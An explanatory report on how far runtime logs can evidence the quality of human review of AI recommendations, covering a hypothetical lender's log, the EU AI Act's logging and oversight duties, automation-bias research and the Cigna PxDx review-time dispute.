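# What Runtime Logs Can and Cannot Show About the Quality of Human Oversight of AI

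## What is a runtime log, and what would good human oversight look like?

A runtime log is a record of events that a software system writes automatically while it is in use. Engineers have long used these logs to find faults, and AI systems routinely produce them. Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system in use and can detect its errors and disregard, correct or stop it. In one form of oversight, used by many organisations, an AI system recommends a decision about a loan, a job application or a medical scan, and a person accepts or changes the recommendation before it takes effect. Some laws now require such oversight, including the European Union's AI Act, which also requires automatic logging. An organisation that has to show that its staff oversaw the system will now usually turn to the logs it already has. How well the logs can show this depends on what they record and on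 what we expect an overseer to achieve.

### What a log holds

The US standards institute NIST defines a log as a record of the events within an organisation's systems and networks. *Logs*, part of the documentation of OpenTelemetry, a software project for collecting data on running programs, adds that each record carries a timestamp. A draft international standard on logging in AI systems, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment, lists what a log entry, the basic unit of a log, can contain: the time, an identifier for the component or user that produced it, a code for the type of event, the data itself (such as the AI's inputs or outputs) and a severity level. One of the draft's examples of an event type is a "user override event", so logs are clearly meant to cover human intervention as well as software faults.

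A hypothetical lender uses an AI system that makes 10,000 loan recommendations a month. Five human reviewers accept each recommendation or override it by deciding differently. One month's log records 400 overrides (an override rate of 4%) and a mean review time of 40 seconds, measured from when a reviewer opens a case to when they decide it. That month, 500 of the recommendations (5%) are wrong, meaning that a careful, fully informed lender would have decided otherwise. The log does not show this, because nobody at the lender knows which 500 they are.

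One entry in that log might look like this:

```json
{
  "timestamp": "2026-10-14T10:42:17Z",
  "source": "loan-review-screen",
  "event": "reviewer_decision",
  "severity": "INFO",
  "trace_id": "c41e07",
  "application_id": "A-20931",
  "input": {"income_eur": 31000, "loan_eur": 12000, "months_in_job": 7},
  "ai_recommendation": "refuse",
  "reviewer_id": "R3",
  "opened_at": "2026-10-14T10:41:37Z",
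  "reviewer_action": "accept",
  "outcome": "refused"
}
```

The sample entry records that reviewer R3 opened the application, the AI recommended refusal, and R3 accepted the recommendation 40 seconds later. This is a good entry by the usual standards of record-keeping. Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, its statement of a common security rule, requires an audit record to establish six things: the type of event, when it happened, where it happened, its source, its outcome and the identity of anyone involved. The entry covers all six, but none of them concerns whether R3 was right to accept the recommendation.

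A log also contains only what somebody decided in advance to record. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, the draft European standard on logging, describes logs as recording events "according to pre-defined criteria". For the purposes of the AI Act, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, which doesn't cover how the reviewer was working. Even the reviewer's identity may be missing. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German engineering association's summary of the ISO/IEC draft, lists user IDs among the fields to capture, but only where privacy permits. These details may change, since Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, noted in June that neither standard was final.

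### Traces and evidence

A log entry describes one event, while a trace describes the path of one request through all the software that handles it. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, each unit of work, called a span, has a start time, an end time, a trace ID shared by all spans of the same request, and, unless it is the top span, the identifier of its parent. Software can use these to reassemble the spans in order, even when they come from different machines. For application A-20931, the trace might start when the form arrived, include a query to a credit bureau and the AI's scoring, and end when the review screen loaded and R3 clicked. The trace ID in the sample entry links it to the rest of the trace, but that field is optional in OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model*, and a log entry without it may be hard to match to its trace later.

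A record becomes evidence when someone uses it to support a particular claim, and the same record can be strong evidence for one claim and worthless for another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of AI systems that act on their surroundings, grades research this way, rating the quality of evidence for a particular claim rather than giving any system a permanent score. Logs should be judged the same way. The sample entry settles a dispute over the date of the refusal, but it helps much less if the applicant says that nobody read the file.

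Security technology alone may not fill this gap. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable, which is valuable where someone might have a motive to alter the record. But *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), which examines what a record must contain before it can support a legal finding about oversight, points out that such a log can prove that nobody altered a record and still fail to show the fact at issue. The paper argues only that records cannot establish a finding if they lack content on which its truth depends, however well preserved they are. Records with that content may still not establish the finding, because they may be untruthful.

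*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for managing AI agents, separates logs, which software emits as it runs, from audit records, which have set rules on retention, access, integrity and accountability. Its record of a human decision covers the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any modifications. The lender's entry lacks two of these items. It gives the data the AI received, which may not be what appeared on R3's screen, and it leaves out whether R3 had the authority to approve a loan the AI would have refused. Adding both would make the entry better evidence of the conditions under which R3 decided, but not of whether the decision was correct.

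### What oversight is for

In the summer of 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German seminar centre, to work out what human oversight of AI should mean. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the resulting framework, defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign people to the role and train them. Oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely and less severe, which is a demanding test. A lender could appoint reviewers, train them and give them an override button without meeting it.

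The group describes three ways of passing it, each harder than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, a person spots an inadequate output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, a person overrides wrong outputs and accepts right ones reliably enough that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The lender's reviewers are there for error detection, but they also need to accept correct recommendations, as in synergy, because each one they overturn is a new mistake.

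Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues that something is wrong until they justify stepping in. To succeed, the overseer must have the cues available, notice them, and interpret them correctly. Suppose the applicant in the sample entry works every summer at a hotel, and the AI has treated the winter gap as a job loss. R3 can catch this error only if the review screen includes several years of bank statements, 40 seconds is long enough to notice the yearly pattern, and R3 recognises the pattern as seasonal work. Any of these conditions can fail without the log recording it.

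Intervention has two preconditions of its own. The overseer must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the intervention must be feasible given its cost and the time available. A reviewer whose manager counts cases per hour may have an override button but little freedom to use it. The group mentions this problem of productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of the AI's output.

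This framework is built on earlier research and does not measure how often real oversight meets its conditions. Gaube and colleagues tried out a template for documenting oversight in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two formally appointed overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. A log of either person's approvals would probably not have revealed this. The template describes how oversight is arranged, but finding out whether that arrangement reduces harm requires tests designed for that purpose.

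### Presence, examination and benefit

"A human reviewed the decision" can mean at least three things. It can mean that someone with the power to decide was present at the point of decision and took an action. It can mean that the person examined the case, looking at the relevant information and forming a judgment. Or it can mean that the review improved outcomes compared with letting the AI's recommendations through unchecked.

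In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for systems built on large language models and found that the literature tends to invoke human oversight without saying who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The Dagstuhl group says that the mere presence of overseers does not guarantee any reduction in risk and may create an illusion of control.

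One claim also does not imply the next. A conscientious reviewer may examine every file and still do no good because the screen omits the one document that matters. Conversely, if the AI tends to recommend large loans it should refuse, a reviewer who rejects every large loan without reading the file might improve the results.

The sample entry is mainly evidence of presence. It is good evidence that someone using R3's account had the case open and accepted the recommendation. It is only weak evidence of examination. R3 spent at most 40 seconds on the open file, but the entry would look the same if R3 had spent 35 of those seconds reading a message on a phone. The entry provides no evidence about benefit, because it contains no information about what the right decision was.

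Benefit is easiest to define using the lender's monthly totals. Assume that every decision is a plain approval or refusal, so that overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it and overriding a correct one creates an error, and count all errors as equally bad. Let *c* be the number of the 400 overrides that fell on wrong recommendations. The reviewers then leave 500 − *c* of the AI's errors in place and add 400 − *c* of their own, which makes 900 − 2*c* wrong decisions. Without review there would be 500, so the reviewers reduce errors only if *c* is above 200, meaning that more than half of their overrides are right. The log would be the same whether all 400 overrides were right, leaving 100 wrong decisions, or all were wrong, leaving 900.

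### Automation bias

Automation bias is the main reason to doubt that having a human present makes oversight good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It leads people to miss problems the machine has not flagged and to act on wrong advice. The causes the report lists include overlooked signs of error, a belief that the machine's judgment is superior, and a general preference for mental shortcuts. At the lender, the shortcut is tempting because a reviewer who accepts everything will be right 19 times out of 20.

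*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately incorrect AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The readers made these errors even though they were all present and presumably looking at the images.

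Other results are milder. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people checking debt-collection cases. On cases the AI got wrong, people with AI assistance tended to be right less often than unassisted people, but the differences were small. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the positive results came from paid online participants with no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing work that matched their jobs found much weaker evidence or none. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive to review properly explains much of the bias. The most dramatic figures may therefore not apply to a lender's professional staff, although the radiologists were also professionals. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that the strength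 of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

The experiment closest to the loan case tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that the professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Deference alone doesn't explain this result, because an earlier account of the same project, from EU Policy Lab (2024), reported that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. They seem to have lacked the ability, or the inclination, to treat good advice differently from bad. A reviewer at the lender with the same weakness could override the AI often, and the log would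 record each override, but few of them would correct a bad loan decision.

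## What does the EU AI Act require to be logged, and what does it require of the people in charge?

The EU AI Act deals with record-keeping in Article 12 and with human oversight in Article 14. Article 14 does not mention logs, and Article 12 refers to Article 14 only once, in a clause on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database). For a lender, these are separate duties, and meeting one does not mean meeting the other.

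Suppose the lender bought its AI system from a software company. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. Because the Act counts credit scoring as a high-risk use, each has some duties about logs and oversight.

### When the duties begin

The duties in Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The main reasons the lawmakers gave were that the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late.

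Many existing systems may stay outside the rules for longer. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect for it, they apply only if its design later changes significantly. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model was placed there before that date, so a software company could keep selling an unchanged loan model after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The lender was already using its system in October 2026, so it would have no obligations under these articles until the software company significantly changed the product's design. Suppose that happens in 2028.

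The amending law did not change the wording of the four articles, but it lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the design rules on logging and oversight, for some regulated products whose own safety rules protect people at least as well. The Commission cannot use this power for credit scoring or to limit Article 26, so a hospital would still have to assign competent overseers even if the Commission relaxed the design rules for its scanner.

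### What the system must record

The European Commission's *Article 12*, the official online text of the record-keeping rule, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to log events automatically throughout its life. Under Article 12(2), the logging must serve three purposes. It must be able to capture events that help to identify when the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a "substantial modification", roughly a change big enough to reopen the question of whether it complies. It must support post-market monitoring, in which the provider tracks how its product performs after sale. It must also help the deployer to monitor the system in operation.

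A log of inputs and recommendations could serve all three purposes at the lender, even if it left out R3's name and decision. Suppose that each winter the AI began refusing far more applicants who had been in their current job for only a few months. An analyst could find that pattern in the log, the lender could report it, and the software company could correct the model.

Article 12 does not list the data that a system like this one must record. The aai-institute also notes, in an engineering guide to the Act, that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to log.

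The three purposes arguably already cover overrides. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, post-market monitoring must allow the provider to evaluate whether its system still complies with requirements that include Article 14. If reviewers never override anything, or seem to override at random, that is relevant to whether people can oversee the system effectively, and the log is the obvious place to look for either pattern.

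However, the Act has no general rule that requires logging overrides, though doing so is a sensible choice for a loan system. Article 12(2) is about tracing how the *system* functions, and it requires that the system be able to record relevant events but does not name any. Article 72 also lets providers collect data from deployers or other sources, so the software company could interview reviewers instead of logging what they do.

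Article 12(3) sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system checked, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The last requirement follows from Article 14(5), which bars a deployer from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

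Even these logs would show little about the quality of a check. If a system matches a face at a stadium entrance to a list of banned visitors and two employees confirm the match, the log must identify both employees. It need not show how long either of them looked at the image, whether one saw the other's answer first, or how often the pair rejects false matches. The start and end times are for the use of the system, which may last hours, not for the employees' check. The minimum fields also don't include the input from searches that found no match, so they may not help trace a banned visitor the system missed.

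### How long the logs must last

Article 19 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The period must also suit the system's intended purpose, and other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, may set a different one.

If only the six-month minimum applied, the lender could delete the sample entry of 14 October 2026 in mid-April 2027. Borrowers can take much longer than that to default, so the lender could lose the record of a bad recommendation before finding out that it was bad. However, the lender might struggle to argue that six months is long enough for a system that judges loans running for years. Financial institutions subject to governance requirements under EU financial services law must keep the logs as part of the documentation that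 law already requires. This rule would cover banks but might not cover some smaller lenders.

Both retention duties concern logs that the high-risk AI system generates automatically. The sample entry came from the loan-review screen. If the software company supplies that screen as part of its AI system, the duties presumably cover the entry. If the lender built the screen itself and feeds the AI's recommendations into it, the lender could argue that the entry is not one of the AI system's logs. The two articles do not settle where the AI system ends. The AI's own log might stop at the recommendation, so this could determine whether the record of R3's action has to be kept.

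### What overseers must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights during normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the product, such as an override button, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second check on every large loan, or do both.

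Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the provider must make possible for overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For R3 they would mean roughly the following:

- R3 understands what the AI can and cannot do, and can monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies, such as a run of refusals for seasonal workers (point a).
- R3 remains aware of automation bias (point b). The Act stresses this for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, which is exactly how the lender uses its AI.
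- R3 can interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a risk score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of default (point c).
- R3 can decide in any particular case not to use the AI, or can disregard, override or reverse its output (point d).
- R3 can intervene in the system's operation, or bring it safely to a halt with a stop button or something similar (point e).

Awareness of automation bias is probably the hardest of the five to document. The lender can show that R3 attended a course on it, but R3 could pass the test and still approve a wrong refusal the same day. The provider only has to *enable* overseers to remain aware of the bias, and nobody has to show that overseers are free of it.

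Every item on the list concerns what people are able to do with the system, not what they actually do. If R3 has a clear screen, good information about the AI and a working override button, and still accepts everything, the software company may well have complied with Article 14(4). A stricter reading would start from the word "effectively" in Article 14(1). If trained reviewers routinely miss the AI's errors, that is some evidence that people cannot oversee the system effectively, whatever features it has. Courts have not had to choose between these readings, because the article does not apply yet.

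A provider has to show that its design meets Article 14 mainly in the technical documentation, not in the log. Under Article 11, this documentation must demonstrate that the system complies with this group of requirements. The provider draws it up before the system goes on the market, and so before R3 has reviewed any applications.

### What the lender itself must do

As the deployer, the lender must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support, under the European Commission's *Article 26*. The article does not define support, but it would naturally include enough time to read a file. A target of 90 cases an hour, or 40 seconds a case, could therefore be a legal problem as well as a practical one.

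Before the 2026 amendments, Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The new version, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, requires only measures to support AI literacy and does not require them to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendments did not change Article 26(2), which requires human overseers to have the competence and training that the job needs, so the lender could not rely on the new wording to excuse an untrained reviewer.

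Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, though they are free to organise their own staff and resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider indicates. The instructions could indirectly make some logging of reviewers compulsory. If the software company's instructions required R3 to enter a reason for every override, the lender would have to make sure R3 did so. Another provider's instructions might not include that requirement. Other laws may impose further duties, including data-protection law, which has a separate test of meaningful human involvement.

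Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor how the AI system operates. If the lender had reason to think that using the system as instructed might put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it would have to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. It would also have to report any serious incident immediately. Banks fulfil the monitoring obligation by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. That exception does not cover the choice of overseers, so a bank would still need competent reviewers with real authority.

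The lender could monitor the AI by tracking its refusals each week by region and type of job, and promptly report suspected problems to the software company, without ever checking whether R3 reads the files. Article 26(5) does not expressly require that check. Poor reviewing could still lead to a breach of Article 26(2), because a reviewer who keeps missing obvious errors may lack the necessary competence or support.

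### Where logging and oversight meet

The two groups of duties barely overlap. Post-market monitoring relates indirectly to every part of Article 14, so the middle column of the table below lists only the more direct links. The fields in the last column are mandatory only for remote biometric identification, so none of them are mandatory for the lender.

| Oversight duty | Logging purpose that bears on it (Article 12(2)) | Mandatory log field that bears on it (Article 12(3), remote biometric identification only) |
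|---|---|---|
| Make effective oversight possible, with measures that suit the risks (14(1)–(3)) | None | None |
| Understand the system, monitor it and detect anomalies (14(4)(a)) | Identifying risks; monitoring operation | Database checked and matching input, in part |
| Remain aware of automation bias (14(4)(b)) | None | None |
| Interpret the output correctly (14(4)(c)) | None | None |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output (14(4)(d)) | None | None |
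| Intervene or stop the system (14(4)(e)) | Identifying risks, if a fault led to the stop | End time of each use, but not the reason it ended |
| Have two people separately confirm an identification (14(5), remote biometric identification only) | None | Identity of the people who verified the result |
| Assign people with competence, training, authority and support (26(2)) | None | Identity of the people who verified the result, which may lead to their training records |
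| Monitor operation, report risks and suspend use (26(5)) | Monitoring operation; identifying risks | Times of use, database checked and matching input, in part |

The closest links are in the rows about monitoring the AI system, which is the purpose Article 12 sets for logs. The rows about a person's judgment are nearly empty, and where a mandatory field does apply, it records the person's identity. Software that matches log fields to Article 14 relies on its maker's interpretation, because the Act does not list required fields for most systems.

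The Act also sets no minimum override rate, review time or catch rate, and no limit on how many cases one reviewer may handle. The only figures these articles attach to logs and overseers are the six-month retention period and the two people who must confirm a biometric match. So the lender's override rate of 4% and mean review time of 40 seconds neither establish compliance nor rule it out.

There is a good case for leaving such figures out, because oversight has to suit the risk and the context. A review time that made sense for a small loan would be useless for stopping an industrial robot. But without figures, the lender cannot know in advance how many of the 500 wrong recommendations its reviewers would have to catch, and an inspector who thinks they catch too few has no figure in the Act to cite.

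### Draft standards and guidelines

Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail. Once the EU publishes a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Two drafts cover logging, CEN's prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970, and Smith described both as unfinished in June 2026. A separate European draft, prEN 18229-3, covers transparency and human oversight.

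It makes sense to separate the subjects, because most events in a log have nothing to do with a reviewer, and no log can give R3 the authority to approve a loan. But a provider could then follow the logging standard in full and gain no presumption that it meets the oversight requirements. Details that would help someone judge a review, such as which documents R3 saw, could also go unrecorded unless one of the two standards requires the provider to log them. The ISO/IEC draft's "user override event" helps only slightly, because naming a type of event does not settle whether a given loan system has to record it or what else the entry should contain.

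On 19 May 2026, the Commission also published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, after an initial deadline in February (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It also noted that the draft is not binding but may shape how national authorities read the law.

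According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft, having a person in the process does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose or the area in which people use it. A high-risk system must have human oversight. The lender therefore could not escape the rules by pointing out that R3 approves every decision.

That draft covers classification, not how well R3 has to review. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that further guidelines would follow to help with compliance. The amended Article 96 requires the Commission to cover Article 26 as well as Articles 8 to 15, so official advice should eventually address both the design of oversight and the people who carry it out. National authorities can also advise, and AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory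 agency, already has a guide to Article 14. The Commission must separately issue guidance on post-market monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the credit-scoring rules begin to apply. The template will be voluntary, so the software company would not have to use it even if it included a field for overrides.

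## Which facts about a human review can an ordinary log establish?

An ordinary log is good evidence of events the software handles. At the lender, it can establish five facts about a review. Each depends on an assumption about how the lender runs its systems, but an auditor can usually check that assumption without knowing what R3 was thinking.

| Fact | Evidence in the lender's log | Assumption |
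|---|---|---|
| A review step existed | A reviewer's decision between the AI's recommendation and the outcome | A person produced the entry, not a script or an "accept all" button |
| Who was logged in | The reviewer's ID | Reviewers do not share accounts or leave them open |
| The order of events | The timestamps | The clocks on different machines agree |
| The reviewer opened the case file | The opening time | The software writes this time when the file appears on screen, not when it loads the queue |
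| An override took effect | An outcome that matches the reviewer's decision | The system that pays out the loans received the same decision |

The clocks matter most when people disagree about the order of events. Suppose the lender's mail server recorded sending the refusal letter for application A-20931 at 10:42:05, but the review screen recorded R3's decision at 10:42:17. Either the letter went out before R3 had finished, which would make the review pointless, or the clocks differ by more than 12 seconds. A trace could settle this if it recorded that R3's decision triggered the letter, since that link does not depend on a clock.

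The log alone cannot establish that an override took effect. The review screen records an outcome when R3 clicks, but a different program may pay out the loan. If a fault in that program restored the AI's original recommendations overnight, some of the month's 400 overrides would exist only in the log. Checking the log against the loan accounts would reveal this.

A complete log can also show that something did not happen. If the software always writes an entry when a reviewer opens a file, a decision without one means that nobody opened the file on that screen. R3 could still have read a printed copy or looked at the bank statements in another program. The log also doesn't record whether a reviewer who opens a file reads it.

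### Was a human able to intervene?

The AI Act is concerned with what overseers are able to do, which is harder to log than what they did. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Jeroen Janssen proposes a criterion for when a record can answer a yes-or-no legal question. It covers questions about whether an event in some legal category stood in a particular relation to another event. The record can answer only if it contains two things:

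- **A typing**, which assigns the recorded events to the legal category. A label that marks a file as personal data is one example.
- **The relation on which the answer depends.** This could be that one document drew on another, or that a permission was in force when someone used it.

We can answer a question from a record if some procedure could work out the true answer from the record's contents in every case the question covers. If two cases would leave identical records but have different true answers, no such procedure exists.

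One of Janssen's four worked examples is the question "was a human able to intervene?" The answer depends on whether a person had the authority and enough time to intervene at the point of decision. Janssen assumes a "bare" log, which records only that an action occurred, when it occurred and whether the system permitted it. The question can't be answered from such a log, because it doesn't record whether anyone had that authority or how much time they had.

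The lender's log is somewhat more detailed, but it has the same problem. Its entry for application A-20931, a €12,000 loan, would be the same whether or not R3 could have reversed the refusal. R3 might have had the authority to approve loans of up to €20,000 against the AI's advice. Or R3's limit might have been €10,000, and the only manager who could approve more might have been on holiday.

Similarly, the entry shows that R3 had at least 40 seconds to decide, because R3 accepted the recommendation 40 seconds after opening the file. It does not show how much longer R3 could have taken. The screen might have stayed open all day, or it might have accepted the recommendation automatically after 45 seconds.

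The lender could fill these gaps with a dated record of each reviewer's approval limit and a field for the time at which a recommendation takes effect if nobody acts. For the approval limits, a staff register that can be matched to the reviewer's ID should be enough, since Janssen's criterion allows any functionally equivalent form. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a *usable* period, because that is a judgment about the work that no log field can supply. If a file takes four minutes to read, for example, 45 seconds is probably not enough.

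Meeting the criterion is necessary but not sufficient, and a reviewer who was able to intervene may still not have looked. The criterion also excludes evaluative and statistical questions, such as whether a system is fair or robust. Whether the lender's reviewers catch enough of the 500 wrong recommendations is presumably such a question, so the criterion does not apply directly to the quality of oversight.

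The criterion may not add much. Janssen acknowledges that it may be trivial if organisations' existing records already contain the typing and the relation. It is also stricter than the standard in much of civil litigation, where a court can often decide on what is more likely than not. A judge who heard that the lender almost always gave its reviewers full authority might conclude that R3 had it, even without a record of R3's limit.

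Janssen has planned an experiment to test the criterion. Three panels of practitioners from fields such as data protection and audit would answer the same questions about the same cases. The first panel would see only an action log, the second would also see how the recorded events relate to each other, and the third would see all of this plus the legal categories. Panel members could answer "cannot determine". If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial in that setting. As of the July 2026 version of the paper, recruitment was still pending and no results were reported.

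### Why logs refute more readily than they prove

A log can disprove a claim of good oversight more easily than it can prove one. R3 can catch an error only if several conditions hold together, such as having enough time to read the file and the authority to act. Evidence that any one of these failed is enough to refute the claim that R3 reviewed the case properly, but evidence that one held does not show that the others did.

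Logged review times can, for example, limit how many files reviewers could have read in full. Assume that nobody can read one of the lender's files in full in less than four minutes, or 240 seconds. Let *p* be the share of files that reviewers read in full. Those files add at least 240*p* seconds to the mean review time, and the other files cannot take less than zero seconds. The mean is 40 seconds, so *p* is at most 40/240, or one in six. Of the month's 10,000 files, reviewers therefore read at most 1,666 in full, which leaves at least 8,334 that they did not.

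Reviewers read at most one in six files in full, and the true share is almost certainly lower. It could be that high only if they decided all the remaining cases instantly. If those cases took ten seconds each, the maximum would fall to 13%, and if every review took exactly 40 seconds, nobody read any file in full. The lender can get a tighter limit by counting the reviews that lasted at least four minutes, because its log holds the time for each case. The calculation from the mean is useful mainly to an outsider who has only the monthly summary.

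The argument assumes that reviewers do all their reading on the logged screen, between the two logged times. At 40 seconds a case, 10,000 cases take about 111 hours a month, or 22 hours for each of the five reviewers. If they work full-time on loan reviews, most of their working month is missing from the log. Reading every file for four minutes would take each of them about 133 hours, which a full-time employee could just about manage. So before accusing the reviewers of skimming, an auditor should find out whether they also read files somewhere else.

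Even if the assumption holds, the calculation shows only that the lender's staff did not read every file in full. They may have triaged sensibly, reading the 1,000 most doubtful files for four minutes each and spending just under 18 seconds on each of the other 9,000, which also gives a mean of 40 seconds. If all 500 wrong recommendations were among the doubtful files, the reviewers could in principle have caught every one.

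The lender could conclude little from a longer mean review time. If the log had shown a mean of five minutes, the reviewers might have read every file in full, or they might have opened each file and left their desks.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", at the US health insurer Cigna. The software compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it medically necessary. If the codes do not match, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff who can deny payment. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

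According to internal documents that ProPublica described, Cigna's doctors used this system to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor described signing off on denials in batches: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

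The documents also make it possible to estimate, without a timer, how long a doctor could have spent on each claim. Cigna gave its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. One of them denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Working eight hours on each of the 41 weekdays in those months, with no other duties, would have allowed just under ten seconds per claim. Working 12 hours every day would have allowed 21 seconds. Unlike the calculation for the lender, this one holds wherever the doctor did the reading, because it includes all the hours in which reading could have happened.

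This depends on the count being right. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the figures in the spreadsheet were total denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them. Cigna seems to have kept the scorecards to manage its doctors' workload, not to prove anything about oversight. They are somewhat more credible on this point because the company had no obvious reason to make its own reviews look hasty.

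Cigna has disputed the story from the start. Cigna (2023) said in a press release that PxDx was simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and that it used the software for about 50 low-cost procedures after patients had received treatment. In a longer statement, Cigna said that the process automatically paid 94% of the claims it covered, that medical directors reviewed those whose codes did not match, and that a physician could resubmit a denied claim with an updated code. Even if PxDx is not AI, the medical directors were in much the same position as R3, since software flagged a decision and a person had to approve it.

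In its answer to a lawsuit by patients in California, Cigna (2025) denied the allegation about the 1.2 seconds but admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company called the figure inaccurate but did not give another. It said that medical directors approved a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

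Much of the disagreement over Cigna is about what the review was supposed to involve. Ten seconds could be enough for a doctor to compare two codes with a policy they know well, though 1.2 seconds could hardly be. Neither is enough to read a patient's medical records. Showing that a review was too short to be adequate therefore requires a minimum time for the specific task.

The times also cannot show how many of the denials were wrong. ProPublica reported that Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician, then paid after an outside reviewer found the test medically necessary. This is one case among hundreds of thousands, and Muney maintained that the system identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. Appeals would not give a reliable count of the errors either, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

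Rucker and Armstrong (2024) reported in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases...* that Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent on coverage decisions. Debby Day, a medical director who handled cases referred by nurses, read medical records and studies before deciding and cleared fewer cases than many colleagues. Day said that managers warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. In one case, she noticed that a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Someone could learn from the time records that Day was slow, but would need the corrected file to see that her extra time had been useful.

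### What the court and regulators did

On 31 March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California issued its first substantial ruling on the PxDx claims, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*. The patients said their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors were the ones using the system. The court held that reading the plan to let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language.

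The court also considered a California law under which only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. It reasoned that a doctor who spends an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm. Here the court used review time directly against a claim of human oversight. However, at this stage it had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so it did not find that the reviews took 1.2 seconds.

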